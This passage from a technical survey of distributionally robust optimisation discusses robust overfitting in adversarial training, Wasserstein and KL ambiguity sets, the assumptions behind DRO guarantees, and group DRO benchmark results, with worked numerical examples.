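A learner that has seen half of those m inputs can avoid classifiers with a weak spot near them. But every remaining candidate has m weak spots near the other 1.5m inputs, and the learner cannot tell which of these will occur. On average, two-thirds of the unseen inputs are near a weak spot, which gives an adversarial error rate of one-third. Because m can be arbitrarily large, no sample size is enough for all such problems.

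A majority vote among any three of the classifiers is right everywhere, because at most one of them errs at any point, but the vote is not a member of the class. Montasser and colleagues proved that a rule from outside the class can solve the problem for every class of finite VC dimension, although their bound on the number of samples can grow exponentially with the VC dimension. In 2022 they constructed an optimal learner and showed that their earlier one could need far more data than necessary.

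This doesn't contradict Birrell and Shen, whose theorem requires losses of limited slope and so excludes the 0–1 loss. Even if the theorem did apply, its complexity term would grow like √(m/n), because the number of distinguishable losses in the example grows exponentially with m.

### Robust overfitting

*Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) provided the experimental evidence that robust training needs more data. Rice, Wong and Kolter repeated a standard adversarial training run on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel, and tracked the network's error under a 10-step attack. The run reduced the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs (passes through the training data). Shortly after the first reduction, the adversarial error on test images briefly fell to 43.2 per cent. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4 per cent, even though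 the adversarial error on the training images kept falling.

Ordinary training rarely harms such networks this much when it runs too long. Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on three other image datasets. They also found that stopping adversarial training early matched the gains of almost all the improved methods others had proposed, which cast doubt on how much those methods had added.

Those figures are dated, and later networks have trained on far more images. Bai, He and colleagues fine-tuned several networks in 2025. Before fine-tuning, the one trained for 2,400 epochs on synthetic images was much more robust than those trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Long training therefore need not ruin robustness when data are plentiful, although the networks also differed in other ways. In September 2026, Kim and Kwon still described the quantitative understanding of how adversarially trained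 classifiers behave statistically as incomplete.

Adversarial risk equals the robust risk over an ∞-Wasserstein ball, which suggests one reason adversarial training generalises poorly. Adversarial training on n samples is ERM with the adversarial loss, so it can overfit like any other form of ERM. Its ambiguity set lets each training image change slightly but doesn't account for some kinds of image being rarer in the sample than under P.

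Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024) write in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* that this is also why Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys proposed combining the two kinds of robustness in 2023. Bennouna and colleagues split the gap between training and test performance into an error from the attack and a statistical error from using the sample in place of P. The split explains why a model can be robust on its training set and fail on new data, but it doesn't on its own explain why the test error rises late in training.

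If nobody attacks the model, the budget ε offers some protection against sampling error, because the worst case over the ball may exceed the true risk. An attacker who uses the whole budget at test time removes that protection. Training with a larger budget than the attacker's typically does not solve the problem because, as Selvi and colleagues point out, the ∞-Wasserstein radius needed for a useful guarantee is too large. Suppose P puts half its mass on each of two clusters a distance of 10 apart, and 48 per cent of the sample falls in the first. Correcting the proportions requires moving 2 per cent of the mass across the gap, so the ∞-Wasserstein distance is at least 10, even though the average distance moved is only about 0.2.

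### Adding a KL set

Bennouna and colleagues let the adversary perturb every input and then choose the worst distribution in the kind of KL set that Van Parys and colleagues had found optimal. The perturbations represent the attack, and the KL radius sampling error. An extended version also lets the attacker corrupt a fraction of the training samples.

Suppose a fixed classifier has an adversarial error rate of 17 per cent on 1,000 samples. We choose the KL radius r so that e^(−rn) = 0.05, which gives r = 0.003. The combined robust risk is then the error rate q above 0.17 that satisfies

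0.17 log(0.17/q) + 0.83 log(0.83/(1 − q)) = 0.003,

or about 20 per cent. The extra three percentage points are the margin for sampling error. As n grows, a margin with this confidence level shrinks to zero, while the perturbation budget stays the same.

A trained network would need a much larger margin, because training selects the network using the same data. Suppose its adversarial error rate is 10 per cent on 50,000 training images and 51 per cent on test images. For one network fixed in advance, a KL radius of about 0.00006 would be enough for the same confidence. Raising the bound from 10 per cent to the test error of 51 per cent takes a radius of 0.38, more than 6,000 times as large. Almost all of that radius makes up for the freedom to choose among a huge number of networks, rather than for chance variation in one network's error rate.

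As with Birrell and Ebrahimi's reweighting, the KL set can't change which classifier is best by adversarial error, so any improvement on test data must come from the smooth loss used in training.

### Adding a Wasserstein ball

Selvi and colleagues add a 1-Wasserstein ball instead and study logistic regression, where they can compute the worst case exactly. Let s be a sample's score, the label times βᵀx, and write b for the dual norm of β. The worst attack with budget ε lowers the score by εb, so the adversarial loss is

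log(1 + exp(−s + εb)).

This is still a convex function of the score with slope at most 1. If labels are fixed, the Lipschitz identity for 1-Wasserstein balls applies, and the combined robust risk on the sample is the average adversarial loss plus rb, where r is the ball's radius in units of distance. (If the attack and the ball use different norms, the two terms contain different dual norms.)

Once a model classifies all the training data with wide margins, the attack has almost no further effect on training, but the penalty rb continues to favour smaller weights. Take b = 1, ε = 0.5 and r = 0.1. The attack raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.201 for a sample with a score of 2, but by only 0.00003 for a sample with a score of 10. The penalty is 0.1 in both cases. Selvi and colleagues also let the adversary change labels at a cost, because they consider the fixed labels of adversarial training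 one of the main causes of robust overfitting.

A ball large enough to contain P may be very conservative, but a second dataset, which may be synthetic, noisy or from a related population, can help shrink the ambiguity set. Another ball is centred on this auxiliary data, with a radius that covers both the sampling error and the distance between the two populations. The ambiguity set is then the intersection of the two balls. If P lies in both, the worst case over the intersection still bounds the adversarial risk under P.

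Suppose, for example, that the loss is the input itself, all the training data are at 0, and all the auxiliary data are at −0.5. If both balls have radius 1, the worst expected loss is 1 over the first ball and 0.5 over the intersection. If the auxiliary data were at 0.5 instead, the worst expected loss would be 1.5 over the second ball and still 1 over the intersection. Auxiliary data therefore lower the bound only if the second ball excludes the distributions in the first ball with the highest expected loss.

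Computing the worst case over the intersection is NP-hard, even with one training sample and one auxiliary sample. The adversary now has to weigh the loss at a new input against its distances from two points, and the resulting objective can have several local maxima. Selvi and colleagues replace the problem with a convex one that never understates the worst case, so the guarantee still holds, though the bound may be looser.

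They tested the method on ten small datasets. They trained on 15 per cent of each, fitted a generator of synthetic auxiliary data to another 45 per cent, and tested on the rest under attacks with a Euclidean budget of 0.05. The error rates, in per cent, were:

| Method | "Audio" data | "Spam" data | Mean of all ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.4 | 11.4 | 23.2 |
| Adversarial training | 21.5 | 10.2 | 21.7 |
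| Adversarial training with auxiliary data mixed in | 17.0 | 10.2 | 19.3 |
| Adversarial training with a Wasserstein ball | 11.8 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| Adversarial training with two intersecting balls | 9.0 | 9.8 | 16.3 |

Adding the Wasserstein ball lowered the error on all ten datasets, and intersecting it with the second ball lowered the error further on all ten. Even without the second ball, the ball around the training data did better than mixing in the auxiliary data. These results support the diagnosis that adversarial training leaves sampling error uncorrected. But none of the five methods combines adversarial training with an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights. That comparison is important because, with fixed labels, the Wasserstein ball is just such a penalty.

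A second experiment suggests that such a penalty would account for much of the gain. The task was to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart after training on 1,000 images. Without an attack, the Wasserstein ball reduced the error from 1.55 to 0.64 per cent. Under an attack with a Euclidean budget of 128/255, it reduced the error of adversarial training from 3.36 to 2.40 per cent, and the second ball reduced it to 2.12 per cent.

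Selvi and colleagues chose all the radii by cross-validation, so their results don't test the theoretical radii, which shrink at the slow coverage rate. More auxiliary data cannot shrink the second radius below the distance between the two populations. With enough training data, the first ball becomes so small that the second no longer usefully narrows it, and the auxiliary data stop helping.

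## What the theorems assume about losses, costs and data

Every guarantee for DRO rests on hypotheses about the loss, the transport cost and the data, and these do not always hold where people invoke the theorem. The main results assume the following:

| Result | Ambiguity set | Loss | Transport cost | Data (independent samples throughout) | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn | 1-Wasserstein ball | any with finite expectation | distance | light tails | n^(−1/d) for d > 2, as a distance |
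| Azizian and colleagues | 2-Wasserstein ball | twice differentiable, average squared gradient above zero | squared distance | convex, bounded space | n^(−1/2), as a distance |
| Le and Malick | transport ball | continuous, compact class, positive critical radius | continuous, zero only between identical points | compact space | n^(−1/2), as a cost |
| Lee and Raginsky | p-Wasserstein ball | bounded, Lipschitz | distance to the power p | bounded space | fixed distance |
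| Birrell and Shen | hard or soft ball | bounded, Lipschitz | zero up to ε, positive beyond | convex space | any, as a cost |
| Stefansson and colleagues | p-Wasserstein ball, p ≥ 2 | squared, linear model | distance to the power p, outcomes fixed | linear model with normal noise | √(log d/n), as a distance |
| Duchi and Namkoong | chi-square set | bounded | none | no further condition | (p log n)/n for p parameters, as a divergence |
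| Van Parys and colleagues | KL set | continuous in the parameters | none | finitely many outcomes | fixed divergence |

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) say in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* that guarantees with small radii typically require strong assumptions on the distribution, such as finite support or very light tails. Le and Malick have since weakened the conditions on the loss considerably, but their theorem still does not cover several common settings.

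### Losses that grow too fast

Take linear regression with the squared loss, and let the adversary move the inputs anywhere in space while the outcomes stay fixed. Write b for the dual norm of the coefficients, and consider a sample that the model fits exactly. In a p-Wasserstein ball of radius r, in units of distance, the adversary can move a share η of the mass by r/η^(1/p). If that mass comes from the fitted sample, its loss rises from zero to r²b²/η^(2/p), which adds

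r²b² η^(1 − 2/p)

to the robust risk. For p below 2 the exponent is negative, so the addition grows without limit as η shrinks. With p = 1, r = 0.1 and b = 1, moving 1 per cent of the mass by 10 adds 1, and moving 0.01 per cent of it by 1,000 adds 100. For p = 2 the addition is r²b² for every η. This is why Stefansson and colleagues exclude p below 2.

An infinite robust risk is still an upper bound on the true risk, but it makes training useless. In robust regression with p below 2, the robust risk is finite only when all the coefficients are zero, because moving the inputs then doesn't change the loss. Training therefore sets every coefficient to zero, whatever the data and however small the radius.

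Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, shows that when the loss is the absolute residual raised to the power α, the robust risk is infinite at every positive radius if p is below α, and finite at every radius if p is at least α. The logistic, hinge and absolute losses of a linear model grow linearly, so their robust risk is finite even for p = 1. The exponential loss that AdaBoost minimises grows faster than any power, so its robust risk is infinite for every finite p.

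Bounding the inputs makes the robust risk finite, but its value then depends on the bound. If no input can move further than D, the adversary can add up to b² r^p D^(2−p) at an exactly fitted sample. With the same p, r and b as before, this is 1 for D = 10 and 100 for D = 1,000. Le and Malick's theorem covers least squares only when the data are bounded. Stefansson and colleagues likewise note that the generic bounds need a Lipschitz loss or a compact domain, and that the squared loss on unbounded data meets neither condition.

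### Losses that jump

The 0–1 loss jumps at the decision boundary, so Le and Malick's theorem excludes it, as do the theorems for Lipschitz losses. The robust risk itself is still well behaved. Nam Ho-Nguyen and Stephen Wright compute it for 1-Wasserstein balls in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*. To turn a correctly classified sample into an error, the adversary must move it to the decision boundary, and it starts with the sample for which this distance is shortest. Let m be that shortest distance. For n equally weighted samples and a radius r of at most m/n,

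worst-case error rate = training error rate + r/m.

Suppose a classifier gets 5 of 100 samples wrong and m = 0.2. With r = 0.001, the adversary can move half of the nearest sample's mass across the boundary, so the worst-case error rate is 5.5 per cent.

For a small enough radius, the robust method therefore selects, among the classifiers with the fewest training errors, the one with the largest m. The hard ball of adversarial training does not favour a larger m in this way. With ε = 0.1, a classifier with m = 0.2 and one with m = 0.5 score the same if both make the same number of errors. For larger radii, Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that the robust method maximises the average distance to the boundary over a certain share of the samples, those closest to it.

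For linear classifiers, the dual formula turns the robust problem into minimising the average of

min(1, max(0, 1 − y·wᵀx))

plus r times the dual norm of the weights w. This is the ramp loss, which equals 1 for every misclassified sample and falls to 0 as the score rises from 0 to 1. The ramp loss is continuous and never lower than the 0–1 loss, so an exact bound on its expected value also bounds the error rate. Le and Malick's theorem supplies such a bound if the data are bounded and the weights are bounded and kept away from zero. For the 0–1 loss itself, they cite a 2022 result by Yang and Gao, whose guarantee is only approximate.

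The ramp loss is not convex, which could make training hard, but standard descent methods appeared to find the global minimum in Ho-Nguyen and Wright's experiments. Ho-Nguyen and Wright also prove that the global minimum is the only stationary point for spherically symmetric distributions.

### What concave certificates relax

A common upper bound on the robust risk is the average loss plus r times the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Chu replaces the constant with a curve. For each distance t, Chu finds the largest rise in loss that moving any single training sample by up to t can cause, and plots it against t^p. The curve is the lowest concave one that is nowhere below this plot. Its height at r^p is an upper bound on the gap between the robust risk and the average loss. This bound requires no Lipschitz constant, derivatives or bounded domain.

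The gain is largest for losses that are steep only over short distances. If the loss is the square root of the absolute residual, its slope is infinite at zero, so the Lipschitz bound is infinite too. With b = 1 and p = 1, Chu's bound on the gap is √r, which is 0.1 for r = 0.01. For half the squared residual, capped at ½, the Lipschitz bound at r = 2 is 2, whereas Chu's is ½, the most that the loss can rise. The certificate does not improve the bound for ReLU layers, the Huber loss or the cross-entropy loss, which can keep their steepest slope over any distance. It also fails for the squared loss when p is below 2, because that loss rises too fast for any concave curve to stay above the rise.

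The certificate even applies to the 0–1 loss. For p = 1, it bounds the rise in the error rate by r/m, up to a maximum of 1, which matches Ho-Nguyen and Wright's exact value for very small radii. At larger radii the bound is loose because it treats every sample as if it were as close to the boundary as the closest one. Suppose a classifier gets 10,000 samples right and their distances to the boundary are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the smallest distance, m, is about 0.0001. At r = 0.001 the true worst-case error rate is about 4.5 per cent, but the certificate gives a bound of 100 per cent.

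Chu also derives a generalisation bound, but it assumes that P lies in the ball and therefore requires the coverage radius, which shrinks slowly. One example is a network the size of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, with 12,288 input dimensions and a billion samples. A conventional bound on the network's complexity is uninformative here because it contains a term of about 365, and Chu presents the new bound as an alternative for such networks. At the rate n^(−1/12,288), however, a billion samples shrink the radius by less than 0.2 per cent. Le and Malick's exact bound holds without a Lipschitz condition, which they need only to limit the overshoot.

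### Costs that are zero or infinite

Adversarial training corresponds to a transport cost that is zero for moves of up to ε and infinite for longer ones. Le and Malick require a cost that is continuous and zero only between identical points. This cost violates both conditions, so their exact bound does not cover adversarial training.

This failure matters because Le and Malick's proof uses a small part of the radius to absorb the sampling error. Here the cost is always zero or infinite, so limiting its average to ρ gives the same ball for every ρ, and no part of the radius can be used this way. For the earlier two-cluster loss, with half of P's mass on each cluster and a gap much wider than ε, the adversarial risk on the sample is the share of sample points in the cluster where the loss is 1. This share is below the true risk of ½ almost half the time, however large n is.

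Raising distance to a high power p gives a cost that resembles the hard limit and satisfies both conditions. The required radius is of order n^(−1/2) in units of cost, which corresponds to a distance of order n^(−1/(2p)). Ignoring constants, the distance for 10,000 samples is 0.01 when p = 1 and 0.63 when p = 10. Reducing the distance to 8/255 with p = 10 would take about 10³⁰ samples.

A better route is to include the attack in the loss and use the ball only for sampling error, as Selvi and colleagues do for logistic regression. If the inputs fill a convex, bounded set, the adversarial version of a continuous loss is also continuous, and, as in Birrell and Shen's bound, the attack does not make the class of losses any richer. The class of adversarial losses therefore satisfies Le and Malick's conditions on compactness and entropy. If its critical radius is positive, their theorem gives an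 exact bound on the adversarial risk from an ordinary transport ball around the data. The critical radius is smaller than without the attack, because the first ε of each move the adversary makes does not count towards the ball's radius.

The infinite cost that usually keeps labels fixed is not continuous either, so Le and Malick assign a finite cost κ to each label change. With ρ = 0.01 and κ = 10, the adversary can flip at most 0.1 per cent of the labels.

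### Neural networks and the critical radius

Networks with continuous activations, including ReLU, satisfy Le and Malick's continuity and entropy conditions if the inputs and parameters stay in bounded sets chosen in advance. But the required radius depends on λ_low, the lower bound on the adversary's penalty per unit of transport cost. For networks, Le and Malick prove only that a positive λ_low exists when the critical radius is positive. Computing its value would require finding the worst inputs for every network in the class, which is NP-hard even for one ReLU network.

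They give estimates only for linear and logistic regression. For least squares with squared distance as the cost, λ_low is at least ½. If the loss bound and the entropy integral are both 1 and δ = 0.05, this bound on λ_low still gives α ≈ 731, so a radius of 0.1 in units of cost requires more than 53 million samples.

Requiring a positive critical radius also rules out some model classes. The radius is zero if some model in the class has a loss that equals its maximum over the sample space at almost every point drawn from P. When P spreads over the whole sample space, that model's loss is constant. Fitting the training set perfectly does not by itself make the radius zero. A network with zero loss on 50,000 training images usually has a positive loss on some new ones, so its loss is not constant under P. Le and Malick consider it unrealistic for a model to fit the true distribution perfectly.

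Yet a network can have a constant loss without fitting the data. If all the weights and biases in the last layer are zero, a classifier gives each of k classes the probability 1/k, and its cross-entropy loss is log k for every input and label. A class that contains all parameter vectors up to a given length includes this network, so the critical radius of that class is zero and the theorem does not apply. To use the theorem, one has to exclude such networks, just as the results for linear classifiers exclude weights near zero.

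The critical radius can also be positive but too small for the theorem to apply at a given sample size. Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the cost is distance, and the class contains a loss that is zero at n evenly spaced points and reaches its maximum midway between neighbouring points. The average distance to the nearest maximum is about 1/(4n), so the critical radius is at most that. The theorem requires n to exceed 16(α + β)² divided by the square of the critical radius, which here is at least 256n²(α + β)². A sample of size n cannot meet this requirement unless α + β is below 1/16. A class that can fit n samples with such a jagged loss is therefore too flexible for the theorem to apply at that sample size.

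### Heavy tails and dependent samples

Le and Malick suggest that truncation could extend their results from compact spaces to normal or heavy-tailed data. This is reasonable for normal data. A standard normal variable exceeds 6 in absolute value with probability about two in a billion, so truncating it there barely changes any ordinary risk.

With heavy tails, the truncated risk may be far from the true one. Suppose the data exceed t with probability t^(−2.5) for every t above 1, and the loss is the squared value. A cut-off at 40 affects about one sample in 10,000 but removes 16 per cent of the expected loss. To remove only 1 per cent, the cut-off must be at 10,000, which makes the largest possible loss 100 million. The certified radius increases at least in proportion to this largest loss.

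Divergence sets do not avoid the problem, because calibrating them by empirical likelihood requires a loss with finite variance, and in this example the variance is infinite.

All the theorems in the table assume independent samples, which rules out much time-series data and many image collections. Suppose a dataset contains ten copies of each of 1,000 independent samples. Its empirical distribution is the same as that of the 1,000 originals, so setting n = 10,000 makes a radius of order n^(−1/2) too small by a factor of √10 (about 3.2). Near-copies, such as successive frames of a video, have almost the same effect. The KL results for Markov chains cover one form of dependence but do not extend to Wasserstein balls.

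### Contaminated training data

The theorems also assume that the samples come from P, whereas real datasets contain measurement errors, wrong labels and sometimes samples inserted deliberately. Robust statistics deals with this problem. In its standard model, due to Peter Huber, each sample comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution with probability ε. In a harsher version, an adversary inspects the n clean samples and replaces up to εn of them.

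Blanchet and colleagues distinguish DRO from robust statistics by whether the learner or the adversary moves first. In DRO, the learner chooses a model and an adversary then changes the distribution on which the model will operate, so the learner minimises the highest expected loss over a set of distributions. In robust statistics, the adversary corrupts the data first, and the learner then chooses a model that will operate on the clean distribution. Because the learner moves last, it can try to undo the corruption by minimising the lowest expected loss over the distributions that the clean data might have had.

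The two approaches can give opposite answers. Suppose 99 of 100 measurements are 0, the other is a faulty reading of 1,000, and the learner estimates the mean with the squared loss. ERM returns the sample mean, 10. A 2-Wasserstein ball of any radius gives the same estimate, because the robust risk is the square of the sum of the root mean square error and the radius. A chi-square set with ρ = 2.706 lets the adversary raise the faulty sample's weight from 1 to about 2.6 per cent, which moves the estimate to 26. The error grows because DRO with this set guards against the outlier's value occurring more often.

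An optimistic choice of weights corrects the error. Blanchet and colleagues describe a method by Jiang and Xie in which the learner picks weights ω_i, whose reciprocals must add up to n², to minimise the weighted squared error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the smallest value for an estimate θ is the square of the average distance between θ and the samples. The best θ is therefore the sample median, here 0. About half the samples must be bad to move the median arbitrarily far, whereas one is enough for the mean.

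More data cannot remove the effect of contamination. For light-tailed data in d dimensions, the best possible error in estimating the mean is of order ε√log(1/ε) + √(d/n), in units of the standard deviation. Blanchet and colleagues derive from earlier work that an optimistic method can attain this rate by searching near the data for distributions whose mean hardly changes when a small share of the mass is removed. However, the training problems of optimistic methods are typically not convex.

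If the loss lies between 0 and M, contaminating a share ε of the distribution arbitrarily changes the risk by at most Mε. A bound of 17 per cent on the error rate becomes 18 per cent with 1 per cent contamination. The ramp loss is bounded, so it also limits the influence of each sample on training, and in Ho-Nguyen and Wright's experiments it performed better than the hinge loss with mislabelled points. There is no such limit for unbounded losses. In the example with the faulty measurement, a 1-Wasserstein ball around the data must have a radius of at least 10 to include the distribution with all its mass at 0.

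*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023) combines the two kinds of protection. In its model, the clean distribution first moves by a p-Wasserstein distance of up to ρ, and an adversary then replaces a share of up to ε of the mass, where ε can be as large as 0.49. The ambiguity set consists of distributions that could have produced the observed data in this way, so a share ε of each one's mass may be missing from the data. If this mass could lie anywhere, an unbounded loss would have infinite robust risk, so a useful bound also needs some restriction on the clean distribution, such as a limit on its variance. The aim is to bound the excess risk when the best model's loss is suitably simple.

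*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) argues that this formulation is not general enough because it cannot express robust mean estimation for p below 2, the range where the squared loss has infinite robust risk over ordinary Wasserstein balls. The resulting model is then vulnerable to outliers in the training set even without a distribution shift. The paper considers contaminated training data followed by a shift at test time.

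It also criticises DORO, a 2021 framework for the same combination. DORO takes the lowest robust risk obtainable by discarding a share ε of the data. The paper objects that DORO's guarantees rest on unconventional assumptions and do not reduce to the classical guarantees when there is no shift.

Discarding data can also conflict with the reason for using DRO. Suppose 1 per cent of the samples have a very high loss. The learner should ignore them if they are errors, but give them more weight if they come from a small group of real cases that the user wants to protect. The user cannot tell which is true from the losses alone, and needs other information, such as a check of the labels or a record of where the samples came from.

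## What experiments show under distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution P that generated the training data and the distribution Q of the data a model is used on. Only experiments can settle whether training on a worst case improves results under such a shift.

If an ambiguity set around P contains Q, a model's robust risk is at least its risk under Q. However, the model with the lowest robust risk need not do best under Q. Suppose model A has a robust risk of 0.3 and a risk under Q of 0.25, while model B's risks are 0.5 and 0.15. The bound holds for both models. DRO selects A, although B performs better under Q. A benchmark in which DRO does worse than ERM therefore doesn't refute the bound. DRO may do worse because the set contains Q along with much worse distributions that never occur, or because it doesn't contain Q at all. A benchmark can test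 whether the sets people choose suit the shifts they face.

### Group DRO

In group DRO, the ambiguity set consists of all mixtures of known groups. As in the method of Hu and colleagues, the adversary can change only the groups' proportions, but here no divergence limits how far it can move them, so the set has no radius. A mixture's expected loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when all the weight is on the worst group:

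robust risk = max over groups g of E[loss in group g].

Training alternates between the adversary and the model. In a simple version, each step multiplies every group's weight by exp(η · its loss), rescales the weights to sum to 1, and updates the model to reduce the weighted loss. With η = 0.01 and constant losses of 0.2 and 1.2, the second group's weight relative to the first grows by 1 per cent per step, or by a factor of 2.7 over 100 steps.

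The best-known experiments are those of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They used three datasets in which an irrelevant attribute usually goes with one label:

- Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear on water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
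- CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
- MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually accompany a contradiction, and only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs combine such a word with an implication.

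Each combination of label and attribute forms a group. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50, an image network, on the first two datasets and BERT, an early language model, on the third. Test accuracies, in per cent, were as follows, with the average first and the worst group second:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard settings | 97.3 / 60.0 | 94.8 / 41.1 | 82.5 / 65.7 |
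| Group DRO, standard settings | 97.4 / 76.9 | 94.7 / 41.1 | 82.0 / 66.4 |
| ERM, strong penalty on the weights | 95.7 / 21.3 | 95.8 / 37.8 | – |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on the weights | 96.6 / 84.6 | 93.5 / 86.7 | – |
| ERM, early stopping | 93.8 / 6.7 | 94.6 / 25.0 | 82.8 / 66.0 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 93.2 / 86.0 | 91.8 / 88.3 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

With standard settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 17 points but barely changed it on the other two datasets. Large gains on both image datasets required a penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one or a much shorter training run. On MultiNLI, only the shorter run helped.

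The lower rows exaggerate the advantage, because strong regularisation reduced ERM's worst-group accuracy on both image datasets. It is fairer to compare each method at its own best settings. In a wider search that did this, worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI were 63.7, 47.8 and 66.4 per cent for ERM and 91.4, 88.9 and 77.7 per cent for group DRO. Group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower. Sagawa and colleagues stopped each run at the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, so the selection used group labels and targeted the same shift that the test measured.

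### Why a perfect fit leaves nothing to reweight

A network with zero loss on every training sample has zero loss under every reweighting of the samples, so it is optimal for both ERM and group DRO. An adversary who can only change the sample weights cannot increase its loss. With standard settings, all the networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained classified at least 99 per cent of the training samples correctly, even in the worst group. They failed because their accuracy was lower on test data than on training data, slightly on average but by a very large margin for the rarest group. Regularisation prevents a perfect fit, so some training loss remains, and the training objective determines how it is distributed among the groups.

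This is partly due to sampling error. To try to correct it, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of samples in the group. On Waterbirds, the best value of C was 2, which adds 0.27 for the group of 56 images and 0.03 for the group of 3,498. Combined with the strong penalty, the correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent. The term has the same 1/√n form as the margins in the statistical bounds, but C came from tuning. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) extends group DRO to cases where each group's own distribution is uncertain.

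Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that sample weights can have no effect on the final model, even when they change at every training step. Suppose a linear model is trained with squared loss on two samples, with inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and outcomes 1 and 3. Each gradient step adds multiples of the two inputs to the coefficients. If the coefficients start at zero, the third stays at zero, and the only exact fit the model can reach is (1, 3, 0). Tripling the weight of the second sample makes the model fit it sooner but doesn't change the final coefficients, and ERM and group DRO converge to the same model.

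The same argument holds approximately for very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. For linear classifiers with the logistic loss, the coefficients grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the largest-margin classifier, however the training examples are weighted. Adding a weak regularisation penalty changes little. In regression, if the regularised network's training loss still falls below ε, its outputs differ from those of ERM by at most order √ε. In a small demonstration on six images of handwritten digits (five zeros and a one), ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO reached the same linear model with a penalty weight of 0.1, but different models with a weight of 10.

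The theorem assumes very long training, so it doesn't rule out the gains from early stopping. The main results also require every sample to keep a positive weight, which excludes methods that drop samples. They don't cover Wasserstein balls or adversarial training either, because these move the inputs, which changes the directions in which the model can learn. Sagawa and colleagues point out that the Wasserstein set used by Sinha and colleagues keeps the training loss above zero. Robust overfitting shows that changing the inputs still doesn't guarantee good results on new data.

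### Data balancing and a better-tuned ERM

Reweighting to a fixed target is simpler than group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues had tried giving all groups equal weight, and this did well on the image datasets, but group DRO was still ahead by between 3 and 13 points. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, repeated the comparison with more extensive tuning. They gave each method 50 random combinations of settings per dataset and ran every combination five times. They also added CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. The worst-group test accuracies, in per cent, were:

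| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Equal weight for each group | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Equal-sized groups, excess samples discarded | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

On the three datasets that both studies used, group DRO's average lead over ERM shrank from 26.7 points in the earlier study to 6.4 in the later one. ERM scored 18 points higher than before, while group DRO scored about 2 points lower. Much of the original advantage therefore seems to have come from a weakly tuned ERM baseline.

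Discarding samples until every Waterbirds group has 56 images leaves 224 of the 4,795. Surprisingly, a network fine-tuned on those 224 had the highest worst-group accuracy in the study. Discarding removes the link between background and label from the data, and it works even when the network fits the remaining images perfectly. With weak regularisation, the method's mean accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, compared with 10.3 for group DRO. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing the groups can lower the worst-group error when the data have heavy tails. The classifier with the largest margin depends on the most extreme samples, and in such data a large group has more extreme samples than a small one.

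MultiNLI is the exception: group DRO beats both kinds of balancing by more than 8 points. Only 7 per cent of its training pairs contain a negation word, so the misleading pattern is mild, and equalising the groups by discarding samples would leave 9,126 of 206,175 pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that discarding this much data lowers accuracy more than removing the pattern raises it. Group DRO can limit the increase in a group's weight to what the group's loss requires. Without MultiNLI, the mean would be 82.2 per cent for discarding samples and 81.3 per cent for group DRO.

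How experimenters select the final model matters more than any of these differences. Idrissi and colleagues selected models by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. When they selected by average validation accuracy instead, the mean worst-group accuracy of group DRO fell by 14.9 points to 65.6 per cent, which is lower than the 73.5 per cent for ERM selected by worst-group accuracy. ERM with group labels only in a small validation set can therefore do better than group DRO that uses group labels in training but not in model selection.

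### Domains absent from the training data

In these four datasets, every test group also occurs in training. Testing on a domain that is missing from training is harder. If the training images are photographs, paintings and cartoons, no mixture of them contains sketches, so the group DRO bound does not limit the risk on sketches.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed for domain generalisation with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for selecting the final model. Carefully implemented ERM matched the best published results on all seven datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm without a selection rule is incomplete, since a researcher who tunes on the held-out domain has information that a real user would lack. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark of shifts that occur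 in practice. According to Zhai and colleagues, results on the two benchmarks show that in most cases neither reweighting nor the variants of DRO improved on ERM, even with early stopping.

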